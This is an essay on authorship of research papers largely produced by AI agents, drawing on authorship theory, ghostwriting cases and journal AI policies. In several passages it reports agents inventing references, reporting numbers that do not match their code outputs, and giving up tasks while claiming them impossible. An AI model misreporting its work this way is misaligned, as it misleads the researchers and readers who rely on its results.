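# Can the listed author of a paper produced by an AI agent be said to have written it?

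## What does it mean to be the author of a research paper?

In the plainest sense, the author of a research paper is a person named on its by-line, under the title. Readers usually assume that the people named there did the research and wrote the text. That assumption is less reliable now that AI research agents can carry out many research steps by themselves, such as choosing a question, running code and drafting text. A researcher can submit an agent-written paper, one whose experiments and text came mostly from such a system, but the name on it will still be a person's. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the authorship guidelines of a selection of journals. Every journal with a policy on AI tools excluded them as authors, on the ground that a tool cannot be held accountable.

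Whether the listed author of a paper produced by an AI agent wrote it depends on what "author" and "wrote" mean, and everyday usage is unsettled. In *What's the Point of Authors?*, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote imagines a researcher whose colleagues have left her off a by-line. She might protest "I'm an author of that paper!", which treats authorship as a matter of contribution, or "I should be an author of that paper!", which treats it as a status that the by-line confers. If authorship is only a conferred status, anyone on the by-line is an author, and the question about agent-written papers is trivial. The harder question is what the person contributed.

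### Credit and accountability

A by-line gives researchers credit, which helps them get jobs, grants and promotion. It also makes them accountable for the paper. They must answer questions about it, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. In 1994 Drummond Rennie and Annette Flanagin described credit and responsibility as two sides of one coin. Kiermer and colleagues argue that the two are inseparable, so that anyone who gets credit for work must answer for it, and anyone who must answer for it deserves credit. This is a standard for good practice, but official guidance often omits it. Of 145 US research universities with authorship guidelines on their websites, only 61 explicitly connected credit with accountability.

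In practice, the person credited as author has often not been the one who did the work. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, took sole authorship of all the papers from his laboratory, although paid assistants did almost all of the experimental work. Habgood-Coote links this partly to the culture of the time, in which readers trusted a gentleman's testimony but not a servant's. Boyle's name made the results believable, and the assistants lost credit for their work.

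Gaspard de Prony's mathematical tables are another example of how credit and authorship can differ. De Prony employed political refugees and out-of-work hairdressers to calculate tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions by repeated addition and subtraction, which according to him was all the mathematics they knew. These workers plausibly deserve credit for the tables. Yet the philosophers Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg argue that only de Prony, perhaps with the mathematicians who set up the calculations, was the tables' author, because nobody else could vouch for them, defend them against a challenge or revise them.

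Large collaborations spread credit so widely that being listed as an author is weak evidence of accountability. In May 2015 physicists at CERN published an improved measurement of the Higgs boson's mass, with 5,154 listed authors drawn from the members of two experiments, ATLAS and CMS. Many of them had not worked on the research, helped write the paper or read it, and a significant number had died before it was published.

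Habgood-Coote examines how much each author of a joint paper must answer for by comparing publication with assertion in conversation. Someone who asserts a claim should believe it, know it to be true, not contradict it elsewhere, and defend or retract it when challenged. Joint authors can share these duties in several ways: every author answers for every claim, each answers for a part, one answers for the whole, or the group answers as a body. Kiermer and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect every member of a multidisciplinary team to answer for everything, and ask instead that each author answer for their own part and at least one person for the whole.

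The philosopher Neil Levy went further, as Pär Segerdahl recounts on The Ethics Blog. Levy argued that almost nobody on a large medical paper can answer for all of it, so journals should either drop responsibility as a condition of authorship or limit it to each author's own contribution. Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that the rule, sensibly read, already limits responsibility in this way, and also requires each author to speak up about suspected faults elsewhere in the study. All of these arrangements assume that colleagues divide the work, so a sole listed author takes on every duty for the whole paper.

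### Goffman's speaker, writer and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" covers several distinct roles. The animator is the body that produces the sounds. The author is whoever chose the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say".

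In political speech, the three roles are easy to tell apart. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary speaking for a head of state. The press secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the head of state is the principal. If the statement contains a promise, the head of state has made it, and journalists will not hold the speechwriter responsible if the government breaks it. When the head of state delivers the speech in person, he or she is both animator and principal, while the speechwriter is still the author.

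Goffman observed that people nonetheless expect one person to fill all three roles, so when they hear someone talk, they assume that the speaker is composing the words and taking the position. Readers of research papers make much the same assumption about by-lines. Speechwriting is a tolerable exception because audiences know that politicians use speechwriters, but there is no such general understanding about research papers.

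O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, apply Goffman's scheme to papers that people write with AI. They rename his author the "designer", who works out how to say what the principal has to say. They argue that an AI system can do much of the designing, but a human must remain the principal.

O'Driscoll and McGreal's version fits a researcher who has a finding and wants help with the prose. It fits an agent-written paper less well because of the change from "author" to "designer". Goffman's author selects the sentiments as well as the words. O'Driscoll and McGreal leave only the form to the designer and give the meanings to the principal, who determines the findings and stands by them. But an AI research agent may supply the finding too, and the person who submits the paper would then be committed to a position that someone, or something,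 else arrived at. Goffman's original version allows for that case because it does not imply that the principal came up with the position.

### Guests and ghosts

When a by-line misrepresents who did the work, researchers speak of guest and ghost authors. A guest author is listed without having made a contribution that qualifies them for authorship, and a ghost author did an author's work but isn't listed. Journals have rules on which contributions qualify, and the best known are the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Neither practice is rare, and Habgood-Coote cites research that found ghost authors behind as many as a fifth of papers in medical journals, as well as a 2005 survey of US grant-holders in which 10% admitted to having assigned authorship inappropriately.

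The two often occur together, as they seem to have done in a 2000 review of the weedkiller Roundup. The review, published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, concluded that Roundup poses no health risk to humans. It listed Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro as authors, none of whom worked for Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup. In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. Retraction Watch reported in *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) that one employee had proposed saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee wrote in the same email that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way.

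The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after the scholars Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes formally asked it to. By then other works had cited the review 614 times. Most of the concerns in the retraction notice were about Monsanto employees' apparent role as unnamed co-writers, though the editor, Martin van den Berg, also objected that the review relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed. Van den Berg tried to put questions to the listed authors, but Kroes and Munro were dead and Williams did not respond.

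Parts of this story are still disputed. Williams's college had found no evidence that he broke its policy against ghostwritten papers. Bayer, which bought Monsanto, points out that the review's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to exposure assessments and for scientific support. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision. Another publisher, Taylor & Francis, has since begun investigating two more glyphosate papers whose authors deny any ghostwriting, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Bayer's defence is the weakest of these replies on authorship, because readers can't tell from thanks for scientific support that the people thanked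 wrote the text.

One can object to all this without finding a false sentence in the review. In Kiermer and colleagues' terms, guest authors take credit for work they cannot answer for, while ghost authors escape accountability for defects in the work and for interests that might have shaped its conclusions. Readers would have read this review of Roundup's safety differently if they had known that Roundup's maker wrote it.

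### From authors to contributors

In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Rennie, Yank and Emanuel argued that authorship suits papers with one author but breaks down as teams grow and their members specialise. As a remedy, they proposed replacing "author" with "contributor". Each paper would list what every contributor had done and name certain contributors as guarantors of the integrity of the entire work.

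The proposal survives mainly in the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, a standard vocabulary introduced in 2015. *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, the official page of NISO, the US standards body that hosts the taxonomy, presents it as a complement to authorship. Its 14 roles are conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. In *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) define conceptualization as forming the overarching aims of the research, investigation as performing the experiments or collecting the evidence, and validation as verifying that the results can be reproduced.

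About 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024 with full text in the Dimensions database used CRediT. Its roles have not changed since 2015, although Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that developments including AI call for an update. They also stress that CRediT does not define who counts as an author. Its fourteen roles include neither understanding the paper nor being its guarantor in the 1997 sense.

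Contributorship has not replaced authorship. One practical reason, according to Kiermer and colleagues, is that the committees that assess researchers may not count contributors, so people listed only as contributors could lose credit. Habgood-Coote would nevertheless replace the single status of author with four roles: contributor, writer, spokesperson and guarantor. He follows this plan in his own paper, which lists about forty contributors and names him alone as writer, spokesperson and guarantor.

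### A standing example

In an invented case, a researcher gives an AI research agent a field and a budget. The agent runs 40 experiments and drafts a 12-page paper, which the researcher submits to a journal as its only listed author. The case has three versions, called approving, checking and directing, which differ in what the researcher does. The researcher picks the research question only in the directing version, and the agent picks it in the other two.

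| Version | What the researcher does | Closest CRediT roles |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Reads the draft once and submits it | Resources, for the computing budget |
| Checking | Reruns the key results and studies the paper until able to defend it | Resources, validation |
| Directing | Does the same checking, but also chose the question and corrected the agent's course along the way | Resources, validation, conceptualization, supervision |

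In all three versions, the agent runs the experiments and drafts the text, which CRediT calls investigation and writing the original draft. The by-line would be the same single name in each.

### Four claims in "wrote it"

Someone who says that the researcher wrote this paper could mean any of four things:

1. The researcher chose the words. A speechwriter does this for a politician.
2. The researcher originated the ideas, by coming up with the question, the method, the results or the argument.
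3. The researcher understands the content, which means grasping why the paper's claims hold and being able to explain, apply and criticise them. Philosophers disagree about what such a grasp consists in.
4. The researcher answers for the paper, as Goffman's principal answers for a speech.

The claims about words and ideas are both claims of origination, meaning that the author produced what is in the paper. For a scientist who works alone and drafts by hand, all four claims are normally true, and "wrote it" is harmless shorthand. The older cases show how easily some of the claims can be true without the others. De Prony's computers produced the numbers in the tables without understanding the mathematics behind them. A head of state answers for sentences that a speechwriter chose. A careful referee may understand a paper better than some of its authors but has no duty to answer for it.

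The four also require different evidence. Drafts and session logs can show who chose the words and where an idea first appeared. They are poor evidence of understanding, which a colleague could test better by asking questions. We may not know whether someone answers for a paper until a reader reports an error.

Composing a paper, having its ideas, understanding it and being accountable for it can also happen at different times. Once a draft exists, later study doesn't change who composed it or who had the ideas in it. But a person can come to understand a text that somebody else produced by working on it for weeks afterwards. Accountability to readers begins when the paper comes out and lasts for as long as people rely on the results.

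## What is left for a person to do when an agent runs the project?

In the documented cases, people mostly choose or narrow the question at the start of a project and decide at the end which results to trust and what to submit. AI research agents do nearly all the coding, experimenting and drafting in between. But the amount of human work varies a lot, even among papers whose text came almost entirely from an agent.

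The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, is a well-known attempt to do research without people. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes its four phases. The system first proposes ideas and drops any that too closely resemble published work. It then writes code, runs experiments and plots the results. Next, it drafts a paper from its notes and plots. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the draft.

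In 2025 the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from AI, but not which. They gave one of the three an average of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and scored the other two lower. The team then withdrew the paper, as arranged beforehand. The workshop was less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions rather than 32%, and the team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours, and Jeff Clune, one of its developers, put the cost at about $140.

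Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, made a similar division of labour a rule. The AI agent had to be the main contributor, like the sole first author of an ordinary paper. People could suggest ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but the agent was to do the coding, figures and writing. The organisers also wanted researchers to be open about what AI did, and they argue in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that existing bans on AI authors give researchers a reason to hide it or play it down.

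### Choosing the question

Even The AI Scientist began with a human choice of topic. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they gave the system the workshop's theme, negative results and unexpected findings in deep learning. The system produced about twenty ideas, all on core machine-learning topics. The team wanted something more applied, so it changed the instructions and got about twenty more, on fields such as agriculture and public health. It then picked three of the roughly forty ideas to develop.

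Nobody rewrote the system's ideas, so the question in the successful paper came from the system. The question was whether a certain penalty during training helps a neural network cope with new combinations of familiar parts. The team chose this question for a paper and rejected 37 others.

Other projects have given agents less room. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out three psychology studies with human participants, using a system owned by a company that employs some of the researchers. The researchers supplied a test of visual working memory, a test of mental rotation and a questionnaire on how vividly people picture things. The agents devised the hypotheses, for example that performance on the two tests has a common limit. But every hypothesis had to concern these three instruments, so the researchers had settled the subject before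 the agents started. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a Google system of the same name that also starts from a problem a person supplies.

In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of the field, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems. That fits current practice, but agents can produce reasonable ideas once they have a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Those papers' authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own initial ones.

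### Searching the literature

Agents can search far more literature than a person has time to read. The system in the psychology studies examined between 1,000 and 3,000 publications for each study. But agents may cite works that do not exist. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that their automated check flagged at least one suspect reference in more than half of the conference's 253 complete submissions. This problem now looks solvable, since Nam and colleagues found no invented references among the 1,814 in ScientistTwo's papers.

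Missing citations are harder to catch. Software can confirm that a cited paper exists, but noticing that an important one is absent usually takes somebody who knows the field. The AI Scientist's workshop paper was about LSTMs, a type of neural network, but did not cite the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced them. Srivastava (2025), in *Notes from an AI-Led Research Project on Pharmacovigilance*, describes a similar lapse in a six-hour project for Agents4Science that searched patients' online posts for unknown drug side effects. Anthropic's model Claude drafted the literature review but never suggested a closely related 2018 study, even when Srivastava asked for related work.

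### Running the experiments

Agents need the least help at this stage. The AI Scientist gets a simple version of an experiment working, then tunes its settings, runs the main experiments and finally removes components one at a time to see which matter. At every step it tries several versions of the code in parallel, debugs those that crash and builds on the best. No person edited the code behind the workshop papers.

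Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a longer job, using a method they call shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the same question as a paper's authors without seeing their findings. They used two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a prediction model have changed in character. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credits. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and assembled complete papers. The only technical fault that needed a person was a bug in the software that ran the agents.

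Experiments on people are a partial exception. In the first psychology study, the agents calculated how many participants they needed and wrote the code to recruit them online. An ethics committee had to approve the work. The researchers then checked the settings and launched the study by hand, and two experimenters monitored messages from the 288 participants throughout. Wehr and colleagues point out that the system could have launched the study itself with a single command, but they kept the manual step so that a person would check the study before anyone took part.

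Srivastava had to finish the code for collecting forum posts by hand. Claude's version could reach only the latest 1,000 posts on a forum, but the project needed posts from years earlier, and Claude could not find a way round the limit. On a strict reading of the conference's rules, the agent should have done this work.

### Judging the results

Agents have been much worse at deciding what their results mean and whether those results are good enough to publish. The original authors gave the two papers from the shadow evaluations a 2 and a 1 on a conference scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, an author of the personas paper, called the agent's experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

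The agents' logs help explain the low grades. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on changes in data tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, although it had 110 hours left. The agents also sent their drafts to automated reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. A researcher who got such reviews might have started again, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

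Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had produced the papers, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members have a reputation for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. However, the team saw most of the failures again when it repeated one project with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

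The AI Scientist's successful paper had more ordinary faults. The team inspected the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. This matters because a network can do well on examples it has already seen without learning anything general. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap. The text also contradicted one of the paper's own charts. It did not make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to, and one reviewer named the wrong part.

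Human experts praised the statistics in the psychology manuscripts but found internal contradictions. One manuscript gave different numbers of participants in different sections. Another had a threshold of 70% in its advance plan and 65% in its analysis. More seriously, the agents had calculated that this second study needed 566 participants, but it reused the first study's data, which included only 277 usable participants. Its main finding was that the relationships it tested were negligible, and half the planned sample is a poor basis for that conclusion.

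A person who reads only the manuscript will miss many faults like these. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents produce 117 computer-science papers and scored them with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool that is given only the manuscript. It rated the papers from one agent, Claude Code, about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR. The team then compared the manuscripts with the code and results behind them. The reported numbers did not match the files in 5% of the papers from OpenAI's Codex, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The team judged none of the 117 good enough for a leading venue. In the approving version of the standing example, the researcher reads the draft once and would have little chance of telling a sound paper from a fabricated one.

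Later results are better. Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo improved on the best published human result in 86 of 107 research problems, and an audit that reran the code reproduced the reported scores. AI reviewers also rated the papers above the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. The audit is much better evidence than the ratings. When Zhang and colleagues tried one of the AI reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, on human papers, it scored accepted papers only a quarter of a point out of 10 higher than rejected ones. In the shadow evaluations, it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts went on to reject.

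ScientistTwo also worked on problems with published scores to beat, so its agents could tell whether they were succeeding. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as an answer. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a person's judgement matters most when there is no agreed measure of success.

Agents have also begun to take over some of the checking. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports on a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server. The agents reviewed one another's studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that agents are reliable checkers when they run the code but produce few new ideas.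 If so, people may soon do less of the routine checking. A listed author who leaves it to agents may get a more accurate paper but will probably know less about it than one who checked it personally.

### Drafting and revising

In nearly all these projects an agent wrote the text and people commented on it. Nobody edited the wording of The AI Scientist's manuscripts. Srivastava had Claude write most sections of the paper, gave it instructions such as "make this sound more academic", and reworked whole paragraphs. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' drafts were so hard to follow that the researchers asked for a more accessible rewrite. The graders still complained about the prose, and both papers ran over the page limit.

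A person can contribute a lot to a paper while editing its text only lightly. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes the Perseverance Composition Engine, a set of AI agents that also composed the paper. One agent drafts, a second compares the draft with its sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. William Waites, the only listed author, designed the engine and developed the theory. During the writing, Waites gave the agents instructions, corrected their errors and settled disputes between them, but did only what the paper calls "very light editing" of the final draft.

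According to a note at the start of the paper, the work took sustained human direction across about 500 composition projects. Each project was a small task of drafting and checking, and a completed one cost 29 cents on average. The count may include work on other documents, since the paper's statistics cover 474 such tasks, only some of which went into composing the paper itself. Still, accepting the engine's first drafts would have been a bad idea, because the agent that checked drafts against their sources classified 52% of those it reviewed as fabricated.

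### Deciding what to submit

People made the final decision about which of The AI Scientist's papers to submit. The system developed each of the three ideas several times from different random starting points. The team then submitted the best manuscript for each idea, after considering whether it suited the workshop, whether the code did what the idea required and whether the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review.

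Lu and colleagues argue that the selection only saved money, because the same papers would have come out anyway, along with others. They are right that choosing a manuscript does not change its text, but the choice does affect what the acceptance proves. One success from three hand-picked manuscripts does not show how often the system's papers would be accepted without selection, and Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this. Kirgis and colleagues similarly complain that when peer review is used to test AI research, developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

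People have also dealt with reviewers. The company Intology announced that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. According to Scientific American, people helped by verifying the results before submission and communicating with the reviewers.

### Measuring the human share

Agents4Science tried to record this division of labour with a checklist. Authors rated each of four stages as at least 95% human, mostly human, mostly AI, or at least 95% AI. The stages were developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, noted that the share of submissions rated at least 95% AI rose across the stages, from under a third for hypotheses to over half for writing.

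Authors put all four stages in the most automated category for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more. The evidence for this is thin, because the conference accepted only 48 papers. About seven of them were in this category, and the rate among submissions would have given about eleven. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was nearly the same for submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

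The categories are also hard to apply, because it isn't obvious what the percentages are percentages of. The idea for Srivastava's project was entirely human, but Claude supplied most of the text. Other contributions are hard to express as a percentage. Claude pointed to an official US database of reported side effects, which the project used to decide whether a finding was new. Many of the supposedly new side effects turned out to be known to doctors already, and Srivastava spent much of the remaining time checking them by hand. Srivastava adds that the checklist had no place for the many times Claude answered the same question again, or for the back-and-forth over wording.

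The conference picked the paper as a spotlight, and Srivastava was surprised to feel ownership of something an AI system had largely made. Srivastava thought this was because steering the project had been creative work too.

The table below orders the cases roughly from least to most human work. It starts with the approving version of the standing example, in which the researcher did less than even The AI Scientist's team.

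| Project | What people settled beforehand | What people did during and after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Approving version of the standing example (invented) | Field and budget | Read the draft once and submitted it |
| 936 agents in 35 laboratories | Hardware, budgets and topics | Had instructions not to code, debug or edit |
| ScientistTwo | Research problem | Did not intervene in the research or writing |
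| The AI Scientist | Workshop theme, then three of about 40 ideas | Picked the best manuscript for each idea |
| Shadow evaluations | Research question and budgets | Fixed a software bug, extended the deadline, asked for a clearer rewrite |
| Psychology studies | Two tests, a questionnaire and the limits of the ethics approval | Checked and launched the data collection, monitored messages, chose figures |
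| Side-effects project with Claude | Research idea | Wrote some of the code, checked findings by hand, guided the text |
| *Artificial Organisations* | Theory, source notes and the engine itself | Directed about 500 small tasks, corrected errors, lightly edited the final draft |

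## What must a listed author have done under journal and conference rules?

Under the most influential rules, a listed author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version and agreed to take responsibility for it. A person can meet these conditions without writing the first draft. Almost all journals also agree that an AI system cannot be an author and that authors should disclose how they used one. They disagree about how much of the work an author may leave to AI.

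### The ICMJE criteria

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets out four criteria, and an author should meet all of them:

1. **Contribution:** a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. **Drafting or review:** drafting the work, or "reviewing it critically for important intellectual content".
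3. **Approval:** final approval of the version that the journal will publish.
4. **Accountability:** an agreement to answer for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The word "or" makes the contribution and drafting criteria easier to meet. Someone who designed a clinical trial but never handled its data can meet the contribution criterion, as can someone who analysed the data from a trial that others designed. A person who drafted nothing can meet the drafting criterion by reviewing the draft critically. ICMJE does not specify whether a critical review has to produce any changes, or how many.

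These alternatives suit teams in which people specialise. But ICMJE applies the criteria to each person separately and does not require the listed authors to have done all the jobs between them. This rarely matters in a human team, because whoever ran the experiments or drafted the text will usually be listed too. With an agent-written paper, every listed author could meet the criteria even if none of them ran an experiment or drafted a sentence.

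Under ICMJE's rules, help such as obtaining funding, general supervision of a research group, or language editing is not enough by itself to make someone an author. People who did only these things belong in the acknowledgements. But anyone who made a substantial contribution should get the chance to work on the manuscript and approve it, because ICMJE does not want teams to disqualify a colleague by never showing them the draft.

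An AI research agent that designed and ran a study would easily meet the contribution and drafting criteria if it were a person. But ICMJE excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

The authors decide who qualifies as an author. ICMJE does not think editors should decide this or settle disputes about it, and refers disputes to the institution where the work took place. This relies on colleagues to object when someone claims too much credit, but the sole listed author of an agent-written paper may have had no colleagues on the project who could object.

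### The 2026 section on AI

ICMJE (2026) announced in January that it had added a section on AI to its recommendations. The section's opening, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, sets out principles for authors, reviewers and editors. Authors should not list or cite an AI as an author. People remain responsible for citing the right sources, obtaining permissions and making sure generated text contains no plagiarism. Editors and reviewers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that may not keep it confidential, unless the authors have agreed. Anyone who uses AI should disclose which tool they used and why.

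The new part for authors, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, largely repeats the guidance that accompanies the authorship criteria. Authors should disclose their use of AI in the cover letter and the paper, and carefully review and edit what it produced. The new part adds that authors may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source, and that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

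ICMJE also gives examples of where a paper should disclose AI use. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements, while AI used for data collection, analysis or figures belongs in the methods section. None of the examples concerns an AI that chose the research question. In the approving and checking versions of the standing example, the researcher could follow all of them and still leave readers thinking a person came up with the question. ICMJE's general request that authors describe how they used AI arguably covers this, but an explicit rule would be better.

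The annotated edition of the recommendations, ICMJE (2026), marks another addition, on access to data. All authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics collaborate with people outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and "be able to participate in the analysis". A researcher who has the agent's files but never opens them would satisfy the general rule.

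### Who may be an author elsewhere

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, excludes AI tools from authorship. It argues that they cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author. The preprint server arXiv took the same position that month and told authors that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. The philosophy journal *Ethics* bars AI tools even as co-authors, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025).

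Surveys show that medical journals commonly exclude AI authors. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* identified 97 journals that mentioned AI in their guidelines, all of which prohibited AI authors. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* found that 22 of 29 orthopaedic and general biomedical journals with AI policies explicitly ruled out AI authors. Most of the other seven still hold people accountable for checking AI-assisted content. Agents4Science was a deliberate exception, requiring an AI agent to be the main contributor to each paper.

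### How much an author may delegate

Some editors have become more permissive. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 but began to allow it, with disclosure, that November. In 2023 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, banned text generated by language models, but it later dropped the ban. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Perils of Using Generative AI to Perform Research Tasks* (2026) reports that a panel of publishers and editors all agreed, some reluctantly, that a complete ban on generative AI would be unreasonable. According to Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use*, journals in the *Nature* group use AI themselves for extras such as summary points, which an author or editor then edits and fact-checks.

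Journals that allow the use of AI do not always allow it to produce the substance of a paper. Of the 97 neurology journals, 93 allowed AI to assist with writing, but only 77 allowed it to generate content, and 16 prohibited that. Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* follows the policies of COPE and of the ACM, a computing society that publishes the proceedings of many conferences. Its main principle is that AI tools may assist scholarly processes but "cannot substitute for them". The agent in the standing example substituted for a person when it ran the experiments and drafted the text.

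Other publishers set different limits. The Goettingen Journal of International Law's *We've Updated Our Article Guidelines* (2025) allows AI to help with language, citations and outlines but not to draft substantive content. Kluwer Law International permits AI in the research and pre-writing phase if authors verify the findings. An agent-written paper would break the Goettingen rule in all three versions of the standing example, however well the researcher had checked it.

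De Gruyter Brill goes further in its *AI-Policy for Authors* and refuses papers generated by AI. Its main reason is that AI tools cannot take responsibility. That is a good reason to require a person to take responsibility for a paper, but a weaker reason to refuse one that a competent person has checked and is prepared to defend.

PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, takes a position between these. According to Manusights' *PLOS ONE's AI Policy*, a commercial guide for authors, they may use AI while preparing and revising a paper, but what the paper reports should be their "own work and ideas". PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* records that the organisation updated its AI policy in 2026 to bring its rules together and clarify what authors should disclose. Routledge (2026) presented the updates to *PLOS Medicine* readers on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine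 policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

A lot depends on what "own" means here. If authors' own ideas are the ones they originated, the researcher doesn't qualify in either the approving or the checking version, because the agent chose the question and produced the findings. If they are the ideas authors accept and stand behind, as Goffman's principal does, the researcher in the checking version has a reasonable claim to them. But "own work" is harder to read so broadly, since it covers the researcher's rerun of the key results but not the 40 original experiments.

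### Weighing a person against a machine

The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) adopted a policy on generative AI in July 2026, which Akira Kato describes in *Generating the New World* (2026), a critical post on EJIL: Talk!, the journal's blog. A submission must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' intellectual contribution must clearly outweigh the AI's. The submission fails if the AI's contribution would have earned a human co-authorship. Editors are to apply this test in line with good academic practice in law.

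This is much stricter than ICMJE's approach. ICMJE asks only whether a person has done enough to be an author, while the EJIL editors also ask whether the AI did too much. Even the directing version of the standing example would fail the EJIL test, because a human colleague who had run 40 experiments and drafted the paper would normally be a co-author.

Kato objects that the test relies on a standard that does not exist. Legal scholars do not agree on when a research assistant deserves co-authorship instead of an acknowledgement. Even collecting the relevant literature requires judgements about relevance that are difficult for an outsider to assess afterwards. Kato also doubts the analogy with human assistants, noting that the policy applies the word "intellectual" to only one side of the comparison. A strict or unclear rule, combined with compulsory disclosure and possible severe sanctions,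 could discourage useful changes in how scholars work.

Another contributor to the blog, Niccolò Ridi, is less critical, calling the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow" in a post on EJIL: Talk!'s *Artificial Intelligence* page. Kato is persuasive about borderline cases such as a long literature search. But an agent that did nearly all the research and drafting is a clear case under existing practice among human colleagues.

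More than 30 international relations journals have signed IA over AI, a 2026 commitment to value "intellectual authorship" over artificial intelligence in what they publish. The commitment leaves the specific rules to each journal.

### What authors must disclose

Many journals do not require authors to disclose help with grammar and spelling. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* asks for a declaration once an AI tool has substantively changed sentence structure or the organisation of the text. Authors who used AI in the research itself should describe it in the methods section. PLOS also exempts rephrasing for clarity, according to Manusights. For other uses, PLOS asks authors to name the tool, describe what they used it for and which parts it affected, and explain how they evaluated its output.

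Asking authors to explain how they checked the work is especially useful when an agent wrote the paper. Without that requirement, a researcher who only approved the paper and one who checked it could submit the same disclosure, naming the agent and listing its tasks. At PLOS, the researcher who only approved it would have to invent a check or admit to having done none.

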